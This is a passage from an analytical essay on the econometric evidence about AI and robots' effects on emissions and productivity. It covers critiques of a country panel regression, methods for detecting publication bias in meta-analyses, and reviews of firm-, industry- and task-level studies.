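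A better test estimates one line for low values of AI and another for high values, and accepts a U-shape only if the slopes have opposite signs and each is significant. *Two-lines* (Simonsohn 2017) proposes this method and a rule for choosing where to divide the data. In the creativity study, the test gave a p-value of 0.81 for the U-shape. Luo and colleagues could run a version with country and year constants in a few minutes.

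### Warnings in the preliminary tests

Before the main regression, Luo and colleagues test several of its assumptions, and the data fail three of the tests.

One test rejects the main regression's assumption that the slopes are the same in every country. Another shows that countries' movements are correlated, so the ordinary t-value of −8.18 isn't reliable.

The third problem is that the unit-root tests indicate a unit root in robots and all three controls but not in the load capacity factor. If the robot variable can drift without limit and the load capacity factor can't, robots can't have a constant long-run effect on the load capacity factor unless movements in the other variables happen to cancel it. Luo and colleagues report no cointegration test to check whether they do. Unit-root tests are unreliable with only 31 years of data, so the load capacity factor may also have a unit root,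 in which case the result could be a spurious regression. Luo and colleagues estimate the equation in levels without discussing either possibility.

### The robustness tables

The table shows the main estimate and six alternatives, with t-values in brackets. The turning points for the alternatives are approximate because they come from rounded coefficients.

| Version | AI | AI squared | Turning point, in robots |
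|---|---|---|---|
| Main regression | −0.0334 (−8.18) | 0.0027 (6.69) | 460 |
| Adding the urban share of the population | −0.0313 (−7.70) | 0.0024 (5.98) | 680 |
| Without 2008 | −0.0337 (−8.14) | 0.0028 (6.75) | 410 |
| Without 2020 and 2021 | −0.0326 (−7.66) | 0.0027 (6.17) | 420 |
| Last year's AI as an instrument | −0.0297 (−7.22) | 0.0023 (5.73) | 640 |
| Driscoll–Kraay standard errors | −0.0334 (−3.28) | 0.0027 (3.18) | 460 |
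| Dynamic common correlated effects | −0.5249 (−2.28) | 0.0245 (2.10) | 45,000 |

The first four alternatives barely change the estimate, but they are weak tests. Removing one or two years from 31 can hardly move the estimate, and the version meant to exclude the financial crisis keeps 2009, when output fell most. The instrument is last year's AI value, which is nearly the same as this year's, so we should expect similar coefficients. Luo and colleagues argue that past values are "predetermined", but past values are still confounded if the confounders last for years.

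With Driscoll–Kraay errors, the coefficients are the same but much less precise. The curve would still pass the U-shape test, but the turning point could be anywhere from about 70 to 10,000 robots, assuming the correlation between the two coefficients is unchanged. That range includes the sample average of 4,400, so we can't tell from the data whether a typical country is past the turning point. Luo and colleagues don't report standard errors clustered by country.

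The common correlated effects estimator is the only one in the article that allows for both shared shocks and different slopes, the two problems that the preliminary tests found. Luo and colleagues describe its results as consistent with the main regression. The signs match, but the turning point is about a hundred times higher, and only seven of the OECD members that JARA lists had more than 45,000 robots in 2023. For a country with the average number of robots, doubling that number raises the load capacity factor by 0.010 in the main regression, which means more robots help the environment, but lowers it by 0.067 with this estimator, which means they harm it.

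The new estimate isn't believable either. It implies that going from no robots to 45,000 lowers the ratio by 2.8, but the highest ratio in the data is 2.578 and a ratio can't fall below zero. One possible reason is that the estimate is an average across countries, so a few extreme countries can dominate it. The number of observations is also odd. A dynamic model normally includes last year's outcome, which removes at least one year per country and would leave no more than 930 observations. The table lists 961 and has no coefficient for last year's outcome.

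### Trade openness

Luo and colleagues also report that trade flattens the U-shape and moves its turning point to the left. They add the products of trade with AI and with AI squared, where trade is exports plus imports as a percentage of GDP. The curve's two coefficients then depend on trade:

coefficient on AI = −0.0475 + 0.0003 × trade

coefficient on AI squared = 0.0035 − 0.00002 × trade

At the average trade level of 83 percent of GDP, the turning point is again about 460 robots. Luo and colleagues mention that the curve flattens as trade rises, but not that it eventually reverses. The coefficient on AI squared reaches zero when trade is about 175 percent of GDP, and above that level the curve bends the other way. Because of rounding, the exact level could be anywhere from about 140 to 240 percent. The highest trade level in the data is 250 percent, so the equation doesn't give a U-shape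 for the most open economies.

The leftward shift is even less certain because it depends on whether 0.00000095 is smaller than 0.00000105. Both numbers are products of rounded coefficients, so rounding alone could reverse their order, and the paper reports no standard error for the difference.

### What survives

The paper lists three limits. Its robot measure covers AI in production but not in other sectors, its results for OECD members may not apply to poorer countries, and total trade doesn't show what a country trades. The paper treats the lagged instrument as having dealt with endogeneity, and it doesn't list the preliminary tests or the distant turning point as limits.

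In every reported version of the regression, increases from a very low recorded number of robots are associated with a worse load capacity factor, and the association weakens as the number grows. The evidence that the association eventually becomes positive is much weaker, because that result depends on the quadratic form and the choice of estimator. Even the decline at low numbers may partly reflect when the IFR began to count a country's robots. These results don't establish that robots caused the change, and they are even weaker evidence about the effects of data centres or software.

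### Ten-minute checks for any such paper

A reader with the tables and a calculator can repeat most of this on another country study:

1. Divide the number of observations by the number of years. The answer should match a list of named countries. Each lag should also remove at least one observation per country.
2. Convert the lowest, average and highest values of the AI variable back into ordinary units. For a variable defined as ln(1 + x), the conversion is e^value − 1. Compare the highest with an official figure, such as the robot counts that JARA posts free of charge.
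3. If there is a squared term, calculate −b1 / (2 × b2) for every column and convert the results. Ask whether the authors' explanation makes sense at that point.
4. Calculate the slope at the average, b1 + 2 × b2 × average AI, for every column. Matching signs on the two coefficients don't guarantee that the slopes match.
5. Multiply the coefficients by a realistic change in AI and compare the result with the range of the outcome. An effect larger than the whole range means that something is wrong.
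6. Find the smallest t-value among the versions of the main result, and see which kind of correlation its standard error allows for.
7. Read the preliminary tests and check whether the main regression makes an assumption that they reject.
8. Look up the instrument. If it is last year's value of the same variable, treat the estimate as a repeat of the main regression.

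## Which results get published

Published regressions are a selected sample of the ones researchers run, because authors, reviewers and editors tend to favour results that are statistically significant or have the expected sign. Economists call this publication selection. It can lead a literature to exaggerate an effect even if no single paper contains a mistake.

### How selection distorts a literature

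Some of the selection happens before anyone submits a paper. A researcher with a country panel can choose among several AI measures, controls, periods and estimators. Trying many combinations and reporting the ones that give the desired result is called specification searching, or p-hacking. Researchers can do this without intending to mislead. For example, someone who expects AI to cut emissions may sincerely take an unexpected sign as evidence of a missing control. If AI has no effect, a researcher who tries 20 independent specifications still has a 64 percent chance of at least one result significant at the 5 percent level. Specifications that use the same data aren't independent, so the real chance is lower, but it is still well above 5 percent.

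*Conventional Wisdom, Meta-Analysis, and Research Revision in Economics* (Gechert, Mey and colleagues, 2024) cites research that followed papers through the publication process and found p-hacking before they were submitted. Editors' initial decisions reduced it somewhat, but reviewers then reinforced it by preferring significant results.

Selection distorts imprecise studies the most, because they need a larger estimate to reach significance. If the true effect is 0.02 and journals publish only significantly positive estimates, the published estimates will be above 0.02 on average, and the least precise studies will overstate the effect the most.

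| Standard error | Smallest significant estimate | Average published estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.020 | 0.028 |
| 0.05 | 0.098 | 0.120 |
| 0.10 | 0.196 | 0.236 |

The most precise studies exaggerate the effect by about 40 percent, and the least precise make it look nearly twelve times too large.

### Three ways to detect it

Researchers can check for this pattern with a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of estimates from many studies. The simplest tool is a funnel plot, which shows each estimate on the horizontal axis and its precision (one divided by the standard error) on the vertical axis. Without selective reporting, precise estimates cluster around the true effect at the top, and imprecise ones spread evenly to both sides at the bottom. If researchers leave out negative results, the bottom left of the funnel is thin or empty.

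The FAT-PET regression puts numbers on the same idea:

estimate = β0 + β1 × standard error + error

The funnel-asymmetry test (FAT) checks whether β1 is zero, as it should be if imprecise studies don't report systematically larger effects. The precision-effect test (PET) checks whether β0 is zero. Because β0 is the estimate the regression predicts for a study with no sampling error, it serves as the corrected effect.

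With the usual weights, which favour precise studies, the three averages in the table give a β1 of 2.3, which correctly indicates selection. But β0 is only 0.005, a quarter of the true effect, because the bias in the most precise studies is smaller than a straight line implies. A variant called PEESE replaces the standard error with its square and gives 0.026, slightly too high. Meta-analysts therefore often report both estimates.

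A model by the economists Isaiah Andrews and Maximilian Kasy estimates how likely each kind of result is to be published. It starts with a distribution of true effects across all studies, including unpublished ones, and adds sampling error to get the t-values that researchers would have found. It then finds the publication probabilities that best reproduce the published t-values. The model sets the probability for significantly positive results to 1, so the other probabilities are relative to that.

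All three methods assume that, without selection, a study's true effect is unrelated to its standard error. This assumption can fail if small studies differ from large ones in some other way, for example because they cover countries instead of firms.

### Robots and productivity

In research on robots and productivity, these methods point to strong selection in favour of positive results. Schneider collected 1,849 estimates from 85 studies, of which 43 cover firms, 12 cover industries and 30 cover countries, regions or cities. Seventeen of the 85 are unpublished, mostly working papers, so the selection in these data doesn't come only from journals.

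Fifty-seven percent of the estimates are significantly positive and 3 percent are significantly negative. The other 40 percent are not significant, but most are also positive. These percentages weight every estimate equally, although one study supplies 549 of them.

The studies measure robots and productivity in different units, so Schneider converts each result into a partial correlation, which runs from −1 to 1:

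partial correlation = t / √(t² + degrees of freedom)

The simple average of the partial correlations is 0.093, but it falls to 0.010 when precise estimates get more weight. A common guideline treats values below 0.07 as too small to matter much. Selective publication would produce this drop, although it could also arise if large datasets show weaker correlations. A t-value of 2.5 corresponds to a partial correlation of 0.24 with 100 degrees of freedom, but only 0.025 with 10,000.

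The table shows the FAT-PET results for the whole sample and for several subsets, with standard errors in brackets.

| Estimates | Number (studies) | Selection (β1) | Effect after correction (β0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,837 (85) | 2.14 (0.39) | 0.0072 (0.0026) |
| Firms | 423 (43) | 1.86 (0.48) | 0.0075 (0.0027) |
| Industries, countries, regions and cities | 1,414 (42) | 2.21 (0.69) | 0.0115 (0.0189) |
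| Using an instrument | 256 (35) | 2.62 (0.54) | 0.0068 (0.0027) |
| Highest-ranked quarter of journals | 350 (18) | 2.78 (0.39) | 0.0021 (0.0023) |
| "Green" productivity | 135 (12) | 3.28 (1.30) | −0.0167 (0.0328) |

A β1 of about 2 indicates severe publication bias, because it means that the typical estimate is about twice its standard error, just enough for significance, whatever the sample size. A real effect should produce larger t-values in larger samples. If the partial correlation were the same in every study, going from 100 to 10,000 degrees of freedom would raise the t-value about tenfold. In Schneider's whole-sample regression, the predicted t-value rises only from 2.2 to 2.9.

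Differences between firm and country studies can't fully explain the asymmetry, because it appears in both. It also appears when Schneider compares only estimates from the same study, where β1 is 3.10. Restricting the sample to higher-ranked journals or to studies that use an instrument doesn't remove it.

The corrected effect for firms is very small and precisely estimated. The corrected effect for larger units has a 95 percent interval of about −0.03 to 0.05, which includes zero but not the simple mean. This estimate combines industries with geographic units, and there is no separate estimate for countries.

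Partial correlations are a poor guide to economic size, since robots could matter a lot to the firms that use them and still explain little of the variation across all firms. The 977 estimates in elasticity form are a better guide, and their average after correction is 0.0031, so doubling the number of robots would raise productivity by about 0.2 percent. FAT-PET can overcorrect, as in the invented example, but Schneider's other corrections also give small effects. The largest is a partial correlation of 0.044, from a version of PEESE that allows for standard errors that are too small.

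### How certain is the "20 times" figure?

In the basic Andrews–Kasy model, significantly negative results are almost 20 times less likely to be published than significantly positive ones. Insignificant negative results are 15 times less likely to be published than significantly positive ones, and insignificant positive results are about six times less likely.

The figure of 20 depends heavily on the model's assumption that the true effects are spread symmetrically around their centre, which is estimated at almost exactly zero. Under that assumption, significantly negative results would be about as common as significantly positive ones without selection. The literature has 19 positive results for every negative one, so nearly all of that imbalance counts as selection in the model. If robots help in most settings and rarely do harm, some of the imbalance reflects the true effects instead.

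Schneider also estimates a version that doesn't assume any particular distribution of true effects. In this version, significantly negative results are about one sixth as likely to appear as significantly positive ones, but the estimate is very imprecise, with a 95 percent interval that extends above one half. Both versions reject the hypothesis of no selection, so it is much clearer that selection exists than how strong it is.

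Selective publication can't explain all of the significantly positive estimates. If robots had no effect anywhere and the probabilities from the basic model applied, only about 18 percent of published estimates would be significantly positive, but 57 percent are. The rest could come from real effects that vary between settings, from biased regressions or standard errors that are too small, or from specification searching. The t-values give some direct evidence of searching, because they become abruptly more common just above 1.96, the threshold for significance. This jump is statistically significant (p = 0.004), but the evidence is weaker after dropping results rounded too coarsely (p = 0.04).

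A meta-analysis also can't correct a bias that all the studies share. Schneider finds no clear difference between estimates made with methods meant to address endogeneity and those made without them, and suggests that either endogeneity matters little here or the usual methods don't work. The second explanation is at least as plausible, given the problems with lagged and shift-share instruments.

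Schneider works at Goethe University Frankfurt and at the VDMA, the German mechanical engineering industry association, and declares that the views in the paper are personal. The VDMA represents robot makers, among others, and would presumably welcome evidence of a large effect, so this affiliation is unlikely to explain the finding that the effect is small.

### How common is this in economics?

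Large downward revisions of estimated effects are common in economics. Gechert and colleagues compared 24 influential meta-analyses with the conventional wisdom. In 17 of them, the corrected effect was substantially closer to zero or had the opposite sign. Seventeen showed statistically significant publication bias, and 16 showed both.

The typical reduction was 45 to 60 percent. It was similar whether Gechert and colleagues took the conventional wisdom from a well-known study or literature review, from the simple average of published estimates, or from GPT-4's summary of what economists believed before each meta-analysis appeared. For example, a famous early study found that 1 percent more public capital raises output by 0.39 percent. The average across later studies was 0.19 percent, and the corrected estimate is 0.11 percent. For minimum wages, studies found on average that a 1 percent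 increase reduces employment by 0.19 percent, but the corrected estimate shows no reduction.

These 24 cases probably overstate the usual revision. About a third were chosen by asking specialists which meta-analyses had overturned conventional wisdom, and the rest needed at least 100 citations, which surprising results may attract more easily. But Gechert and colleagues cite a broader survey of 64,076 estimates in 159 areas of economics, which found that reported results are typically at least twice as large as they should be.

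The drop of almost 90 percent in Schneider's average isn't directly comparable with these figures. Gechert and colleagues excluded meta-analyses that report only partial correlations because such numbers have no direct economic interpretation.

### Two literatures without a clear bias

Not every literature shows selective publication. In *Assessing the impact of AI on the labor market* (2025), Carbonara, Santarelli and Tripathi used partial correlations and FAT-PET to analyse 371 estimates from 19 studies published between 2019 and 2024. They found neither publication bias nor a significant effect of AI.

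The asymmetry test is weaker evidence than it may seem, because with only nineteen studies it could miss a moderate bias. The studies also measure different outcomes, including employment, wages, productivity, skill demand and job vacancies. If AI raised productivity and lowered employment, the two effects could cancel out in the average, and so could the biases from selectively publishing each. Robustness checks in the meta-analysis show that results depend on how researchers measure AI adoption and which econometric methods they use.

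Two of its authors, Carbonara and Santarelli, later compared it with two other meta-analyses in *The Labor Market Impact of Generative AI*. They write in the abstract that recent meta-analyses detect "no robust signs of publication bias", but in the text they report bias in both of the others, one on robots and jobs and one by Coupé and Wu (2025), *The Impact of Generative AI on Productivity*. The published version of the robot study, *Robots vs. workers* (Guarascio, Piccirillo and Reljic, 2025), finds a bias towards negative effects on wages and a negligible effect after correction. Together with Schneider's result, this suggests that the robot literature exaggerates productivity gains and wage losses, both of which a simple story of machines replacing workers predicts.

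The other example is closer to research on AI and emissions. *The effect of FDI on environmental emissions* (Demena and Afesorgbor, 2020) analysed 1,006 elasticities from 65 studies of foreign direct investment. Economists hypothesise that this investment may raise emissions, because companies move dirty production to countries with weak rules, or lower them, because companies bring cleaner technology. The published results split 54 to 46 percent between the two signs, and the funnel plot looks symmetric. The preferred model shows no selection, although a version that compares estimates within each study does. The corrected effect is practically zero.

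When theory allows an effect to be either positive or negative, both results may be easier to publish. Gechert and colleagues cite a comparison of 87 economic literatures that found less publication bias in those with more debate between rival theories.

Demena and Afesorgbor nevertheless conclude that foreign investment reduces emissions. When they add variables for each study's data, methods and controls, a 10 percent increase in investment goes with 2 percent lower emissions. Their conclusion therefore depends on which differences between studies they include in the model, and meta-analysts have some of the same freedom to choose a specification as the researchers whose work they summarise.

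### AI and emissions

There appears to be no published meta-analysis of AI and emissions across countries, although a full search of research databases might find one. *How Does AI Technology Innovation Drive Carbon Emission Efficiency?* (Zhang, Li and Wang, 2026) uses a "meta-frontier analysis" of 75 countries, which compares how efficiently groups of countries produce and does not summarize earlier studies.

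The closest evidence is probably Schneider's subset of studies on "green" productivity, which counts emissions and waste as undesirable output. It has the highest β1 of the subsets in the table and no detectable effect after correction. But it contains only 12 studies, all about robots.

The direction of any selection in the AI and emissions literature is hard to guess because journals publish reductions, increases and curved relationships. They may have no general preference for one sign but still prefer significant results. FAT-PET can miss this kind of selection because exaggerated increases and exaggerated reductions balance out. A funnel plot would then have a gap in the middle instead of on one side. In the data on foreign investment, nearly half of the negative estimates are not significant, so the gap can't be large there. The 15 studies that Luo and colleagues list can't show whether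 research on AI has such a gap, because a list of main findings leaves out the many insignificant estimates in the papers' tables.

A meta-analysis would also have to deal with curved relationships. Schneider converts a regression with a squared term into its slope at the average number of robots. Because papers rarely report the covariance between the two coefficients, Schneider approximates the slope's standard error by assuming that their errors are unrelated. For the main regression of Luo and colleagues, this gives a benefit with a t-value of about 1.5. The errors in the linear and squared terms' coefficients usually offset each other, so the correct t-value is higher. The turning point's confidence interval implies that the t-value is above 2 if the ordinary standard errors are right. Authors could prevent this problem by reporting the slope at the average and its standard error.

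### One design, many papers

Many of the country studies run much the same regression with a different outcome, country group or estimator.

Two more examples are *Does artificial intelligence reduce carbon emissions in OECD and BRICS?* (Hamadou, Wicaksono and Hamidi) and *Can artificial intelligence mitigate environmental inequality?* (2025). The table compares them with four others.

| Study | Countries | Outcome | Distinctive feature |
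|---|---|---|---|
| Danish and Khan | 20 OECD members | Carbon dioxide emissions | Budgets for nuclear energy technology |
| Ngepah and colleagues | 29 developed, 18 emerging | Carbon emissions | Bayesian regression |
| Hamadou and colleagues | OECD and BRICS | Carbon emissions | Role of research and development |
| Konat and colleagues | 9 industrial economies | Carbon emissions | Investment in AI |
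| Zhang and colleagues | 75 | Carbon emission efficiency | Machine learning and frontier analysis |
| *Can artificial intelligence mitigate environmental inequality?* | Several, at different stages of development | Environmental inequality | Separate results by quantile |

Cross-country regressions on AI development appear in a wide range of journals. Zhang and colleagues published in *Sustainable Development*, the study of environmental inequality is in *Borsa Istanbul Review*, a finance and economics journal, and Luo and colleagues published in *Scientific Reports*, which covers all the natural sciences.

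Repeating a regression on new data is a good way to find out whether a result holds, so similar designs are not evidence of misconduct. However, these papers are poor replications because they usually change several things at once. When two of them disagree, a reader can't tell whether the countries, the AI measure or the estimator caused the difference.

Authors often present a new estimator as their paper's contribution. Danish and Khan, for example, contrast the "conventional panel techniques" of earlier research with their quantile regression, which estimates separate effects for countries with low and high emissions. Newer methods don't necessarily give more cautious results. In Schneider's data on robots and productivity, quantile regressions are associated with more positive results than other methods, even after accounting for many other differences between studies.

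Five AI measures, six outcomes, five country groups and four estimators give 600 possible papers. If AI had no effect on any of the outcomes and every test worked properly, about 30 would still find a result significant at the 5 percent level. Each of those 30 could be honest and correctly calculated, but a reader who saw only them would wrongly conclude that AI affects the outcomes. The short, trending panels in this literature can produce several times as many false positives. Running all 600 regressions and drafting the papers would cost less than 1,000 dollars at the fees Zhu and Wang report for their automated research system.

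### What data sharing can do

Access to data and code lets other researchers see how much a result depends on the choices behind it, as Bekhtiar and colleagues did with the robot estimates of Graetz and Michaels. Access varies among the country studies of AI. Shin and Kang published their data, while Luo and colleagues provide theirs on request.

Gechert and colleagues cite a comparison of 345 economic meta-analyses which suggests that journals can reduce both exaggerated effects and publication bias by making data sharing compulsory. Standards for meta-analyses have also become stricter. Under *Reporting Guidelines for Meta-Analysis in Economics* (Cook, Bartoš and colleagues, 2026), authors should investigate publication bias unless they have good reason to expect none, and state whether they share their data and the code for their main analyses. Authors who use AI to select or code studies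 should also disclose it and, by default, have a person check at least a tenth of the work.

Some economists also propose that journals review a study's design before anyone knows the results. This is harder for country panels than for experiments, because most of the data are already public and a researcher can run the regression before proposing it. But countries add new statistics every year, so researchers could publish their equation now and commit to testing it on data from future years.

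## Evidence from firms, industries and localities

Studies of firms, industries and local areas measure AI use more directly, and they can often compare ones that share a government, laws and recessions. They mostly find small average productivity gains so far and no general reduction in emissions, even though AI speeds up many tasks considerably.

### Computing jobs and emissions in US commuting zones

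In *Data, Power and Emissions* (2025), Bonfiglioli, Crinò and colleagues followed 722 US commuting zones (groups of counties that people commute within) from 2002 to 2022. They conclude that carbon dioxide emissions grew faster where AI spread faster.

Bonfiglioli and colleagues count jobs in 13 computing occupations because there are no local statistics on AI use for most of this period. Their variable is the change in these jobs over five years, divided by the zone's total employment in 2000. This is a broad proxy that includes data scientists but also web developers and user support staff. Their definition of AI, algorithms applied to big data, is also broad and covers search engines and targeted advertising. The variable therefore mostly tracks the growth of the digital economy.

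The regression has a constant for each zone and one for each state in each period. Zones in the same state face the same state and national policies, so these constants remove many of the confounders that country panels leave in. Bonfiglioli and colleagues also use a shift-share instrument, which combines each zone's industries in 1990 with the national growth of computing jobs in 210 industries. Its F-statistic is 53, well above the usual threshold of 10.

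The table uses the main estimates to show the change associated with average growth in computing jobs (0.2 percent of a zone's initial employment every five years).

| Outcome | Change per five years | Significant at 5 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Total emissions | +0.26 million tonnes of carbon | Yes |
| Population | +0.8 percent | Yes |
| Emissions per person aged 16 or over | +0.04 tonnes of carbon | No |
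| Emissions from electricity, per person aged 16 or over | +0.25 tonnes of carbon | Yes |
| Electricity generated | −0.18 terawatt-hours | No |
| Non-renewable share of electricity | +1.5 percentage points | Yes |

Total emissions rise, but so does population, and emissions per person don't clearly change. Bonfiglioli and colleagues therefore attribute the increase mainly to scale, meaning that AI draws more people and businesses into a zone. They find no sign that industries' production methods became dirtier, and they find that jobs shifted slightly towards industries that use less energy.

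A scale effect in one zone may not raise emissions nationally. If a software company moves a thousand employees from one city to another, emissions rise in the second city and fall in the first. The regression would attribute the difference to AI even if the US total stayed the same. Bonfiglioli and colleagues acknowledge that their design identifies only local effects.

### Is the estimated effect too large?

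Bonfiglioli and colleagues calculate that without growth in computing jobs, emissions in the average zone would have fallen by 34.3 percent instead of 25 percent. They warn that this is not a true counterfactual, because their method excludes any nationwide effects of AI.

Data centres' electricity use provides a rough check. Bonfiglioli and colleagues cite a 2024 projection by Davenport and colleagues that data centres will use 8 percent of US electricity by 2030, up from 3 percent in 2022. Electricity generation produces about 35 percent of US carbon dioxide emissions. If data centres use the average mix of power, they caused about 1 percent of US emissions in 2022 (0.03 × 0.35), and not all of that was for AI. At 8 percent of electricity, they would cause nearly 3 percent. Data centres alone therefore can't explain a gap of nine percentage points in the average zone.

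Population growth doesn't explain the gap either, since an extra 0.8 percent every five years adds up to about 3 percent over the whole period. One possible reason for the mismatch is that the regression measures emissions in tonnes. It assumes that the same growth in computing jobs, relative to employment, adds as many tonnes in a small rural zone as in Los Angeles, so the largest cities may strongly influence the result.

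The sign of the estimate is more reliable than its size. Bonfiglioli and colleagues' main coefficient on total emissions is 132, and their other instrumented estimates in the main text range from 78, with no controls beyond the constants, to 314. The coefficient more than doubles when they leave out the zones with the fastest growth in computing jobs, exclude industries that develop AI, or control for the previous period's change in emissions. It is positive in every version, and significant at the 5 percent level in all but the one without controls. They also find that growth in computing jobs in 2017–2022 does not "predict" emissions in 2002–2007, which it would if the same zones had always been on a different path.

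The instrument could still affect emissions directly, since places with many finance and software companies in 1990 may have grown for reasons unrelated to AI. Bonfiglioli and colleagues calculate that their 90 percent confidence interval would include zero only if this direct effect were at least 30 to 40 percent as large as the effect of AI. A direct effect that large is possible but would be substantial.

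### Data centres and the power mix

Electricity is the exception to the scale explanation. Emissions from power generation rise even per person, while the amount generated does not, so the power must be coming from dirtier sources. Bonfiglioli and colleagues suggest that data centres need a steady supply, which wind and solar can't easily provide.

Bonfiglioli and colleagues located 2,194 data centres and matched them with power plants. Plants closer to data centres emit more carbon dioxide, generate more electricity and rely more on non-renewable sources, after controlling for the size and distance of the nearest city. Because developers may also choose to build data centres near large conventional plants, the researchers use AI exposure in neighbouring zones as an instrument for distance. They report the same pattern for emissions and fuel.

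This evidence has some limitations. The list contains data centres that operate today, while the power plant data go back to the 2000s, when many of these centres didn't exist. The non-renewable category includes nuclear power, so a larger non-renewable share doesn't always mean dirtier power. Wind farms also tend to be built in rural areas with few computing jobs, which would produce some of the same pattern without any data centres. The controls for land use and terrain reduce this problem but may not remove it.

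The data end in 2022, so they cover almost none of the boom in generative AI. Large language models use much more energy than earlier AI, and the effect on the power mix could now be larger.

### AI adoption and emission intensity in EU industries

*Do Sectoral AI Adoption Rates Reduce Carbon Intensity?* (He and Yang) uses a better measure of AI, the share of firms in each industry that use it, but has only two years of data, 2021 and 2023. It regresses greenhouse gas emissions per euro of output on this share for broad industries in 31 European countries, with a constant for each industry in each country and one for each year.

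The estimates show no clear average association between AI adoption and emission intensity. An extra percentage point of adoption is associated with 0.25 percent lower emission intensity (standard error 0.30). For a ten-point increase in adoption, the 95 percent interval runs from a reduction of about 8 percent to an increase of about 4 percent. This doesn't show that AI has no effect, since an 8 percent reduction would matter a great deal for climate policy.

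He and Yang also write in the abstract that AI adoption goes with meaningful reductions in energy-intensive manufacturing and in some services. In the main text they explain how they would test this and what a negative coefficient would mean, but they report no coefficients for these groups. Until readers can see the estimates and their standard errors, the null average is the better-supported finding.

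The table also lists 671 observations, but 327 combinations of country and industry over two years would give at most 654. Some combinations must appear more than once, perhaps because He and Yang assigned several detailed industry codes to the same broad industry.

Even a precise estimate for emission intensity would leave out scale effects. It would also miss most emissions from data centres, which official accounts assign to the electricity industry and not to the firms that use the AI.

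### European firms that adopt AI

Studies of firms can follow the same company before and after it adopts AI, or compare it with a similar company that doesn't. In *AI adoption, productivity and employment*, a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements, Aldasoro and colleagues (2026) use survey and balance sheet data on more than 12,000 firms in the EU and the United States to estimate that AI raises output per worker by 4 percent.

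Firms that adopt AI differ from those that don't, so Aldasoro and colleagues use American firms to construct an instrument. They match each European firm with US firms similar in industry, size, investment intensity and other characteristics, as Slashdot's *Study of 12,000 EU Firms Finds AI's Productivity Gains Are Real* describes. They use the adoption rate among those US firms to predict whether the European firm uses AI. A European manager's talent can't affect how many similar US firms use AI, so the instrument removes selection based on that talent.

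Using US firms' AI adoption as an instrument for adoption by matched European firms doesn't remove influences that both groups share. If demand for the products of large, investment-heavy software companies grows in both the US and Europe, the US firms adopt more AI and the European ones become more productive, even if AI isn't the reason. The 23-country study described earlier, which used the spread of AI in a firm's industry and region as its instrument, found an average gain near zero, so results of this kind depend on the instrument.

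Aldasoro and colleagues attribute the 4 percent gain to capital deepening, meaning that workers have more equipment and software. The gain in total factor productivity is therefore probably smaller. They find no short-run reduction in employment. The gains are mostly in medium and large firms, and firms benefit more if they also invest in data, software and training.

Siedschlag and Duran (2025) use Irish data from 2013 to 2024 and describe the average productivity gains from adopting AI as "small, delayed, and short-lived". They match each adopting firm with firms that looked about equally likely to adopt AI but didn't, and compare how productivity changed in the two groups over successive years after adoption. Tracking several years can show whether a gain fades, which a single before-and-after comparison can't.

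The method works only if the matched firms are alike. A company may adopt AI because its managers expect new orders that don't yet appear in the data, and the comparison would then count growth from those orders as an effect of AI. Siedschlag and Duran find larger and more lasting gains among firms that use AI for marketing, administration or computer security, and among those that automate office workflows. These differences are plausible, but a study that examines many uses of AI is likely to find some that look successful by chance.

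### What executives report

*Global Evidence on Business Use of AI* (National Bureau of Economic Research, 2026) summarises the results of a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Researchers at Macquarie University in Australia, the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta and the British and German central banks asked them the same questions between November 2025 and January 2026.

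About 69 percent of the firms used AI, but 89 percent of executives said it had not affected output per worker over the previous three years. The average estimated gain was 0.29 percent. Over the next three years, executives expected productivity to rise by a further 1.4 percent and employment to fall by 0.7 percent. American executives expected productivity to rise by 2.3 percent, while American employees expected 0.9 percent.

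Executives in all four countries answered the same questions, so their answers are easier to compare across countries than most data on AI, but they are opinions. An executive can't see how the firm would have done without AI, and may not notice a gain of 1 or 2 percent among the year's other changes.

These answers are hard to reconcile with the estimate by Aldasoro and colleagues. If every firm that uses AI gained 4 percent, an adoption rate of 69 percent would imply an average gain of 2.8 percent, nearly ten times what executives report. Some firms in the survey may use AI too lightly for it to matter, executives may credit the gains to the investment that came with AI, or the instrument may overstate the effect. The true average for these years probably lies between the two figures.

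### Faster-growing industries

Two recent studies find an industry-level link between AI and productivity. According to the OECD's *Productivity growth in a challenging global environment* (2026), Bick and colleagues studied industries in 31 countries and found that, in Europe and the United States, output per hour grew faster over 2022–2024 in industries with higher AI adoption. Çakır Melek and Miller found a similar pattern in some US industries, but not in most.

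The industries that use the most AI, such as IT and professional services, differ from farming or construction in many other ways. For example, they may have gained more from remote work or earlier investment in software. A correlation over two or three years can't separate these influences from the effect of AI.

National figures are even harder to interpret. Output per hour in the United States grew by 2.2 percent in 2024, more than double its average rate for 2010–2019, and the OECD calls this an early, tentative signal consistent with AI raising productivity. But preliminary figures show US productivity growth slowing to 1.7 percent in 2025, while growth in the EU rose from 0.2 to 1.4 percent. AI can't easily explain both changes, since adoption was growing in both economies. Productivity growth often moves by a percentage point from one year to the next for other reasons.

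### Experiments on single tasks

The largest estimates come from studies of individual tasks. Coupé and Wu collected 1,161 estimates of how generative AI changes the speed, quantity or quality of work, and their preferred average is a 17 percent gain. Most of the 41 underlying studies are experiments that give AI to randomly chosen people, which largely solves the problem of selection. The most common task is writing software, and others include customer support, designing advertisements and office work.

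The estimates vary widely around the average. Nearly 17 percent are zero or negative, and sampling error explains almost none of the variation. The gain is about 22 percent for measures of quantity, such as items produced per hour, and 8 percent for measures of quality, though the difference is not statistically significant.

Publication bias adds further uncertainty. The average is 16.7 percent before any correction, 7.4 percent with the FAT-PET regression, and 16.7 percent again with PEESE. Coupé and Wu follow the common rule of using PEESE once FAT-PET has found an effect, but FAT-PET fits their data better by the statistical criterion they use to choose between ways of weighting the studies. When they use partial correlations instead of percentages, their preferred models show little sign of bias. A range of 7 to 17 percent reflects the evidence better than either figure alone.

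These gains also come from tools available by early 2025. More capable systems may help more, or may take over a task entirely. The experiments don't measure the effect of a full takeover because they study people working with AI.

### Why task gains may not reach national statistics

A 17 percent gain on a task affects the economy only to the extent that people use AI for that task. Ropele and Tagliabracci (2026) found in *The Economic Impact of Artificial Intelligence* that only about 10 percent of Italian firms used AI in 2024. Firms that use it may use it little. In the survey that NBER summarises, American employees used AI for an average of 1.8 hours a week. If they were 17 percent more productive during those hours, they would gain the equivalent of 0.3 hours of work, or about 0.8 percent of a 40-hour week. With a gain of 7.4 percent, the result would be 0.3 percent, close to what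 executives report.

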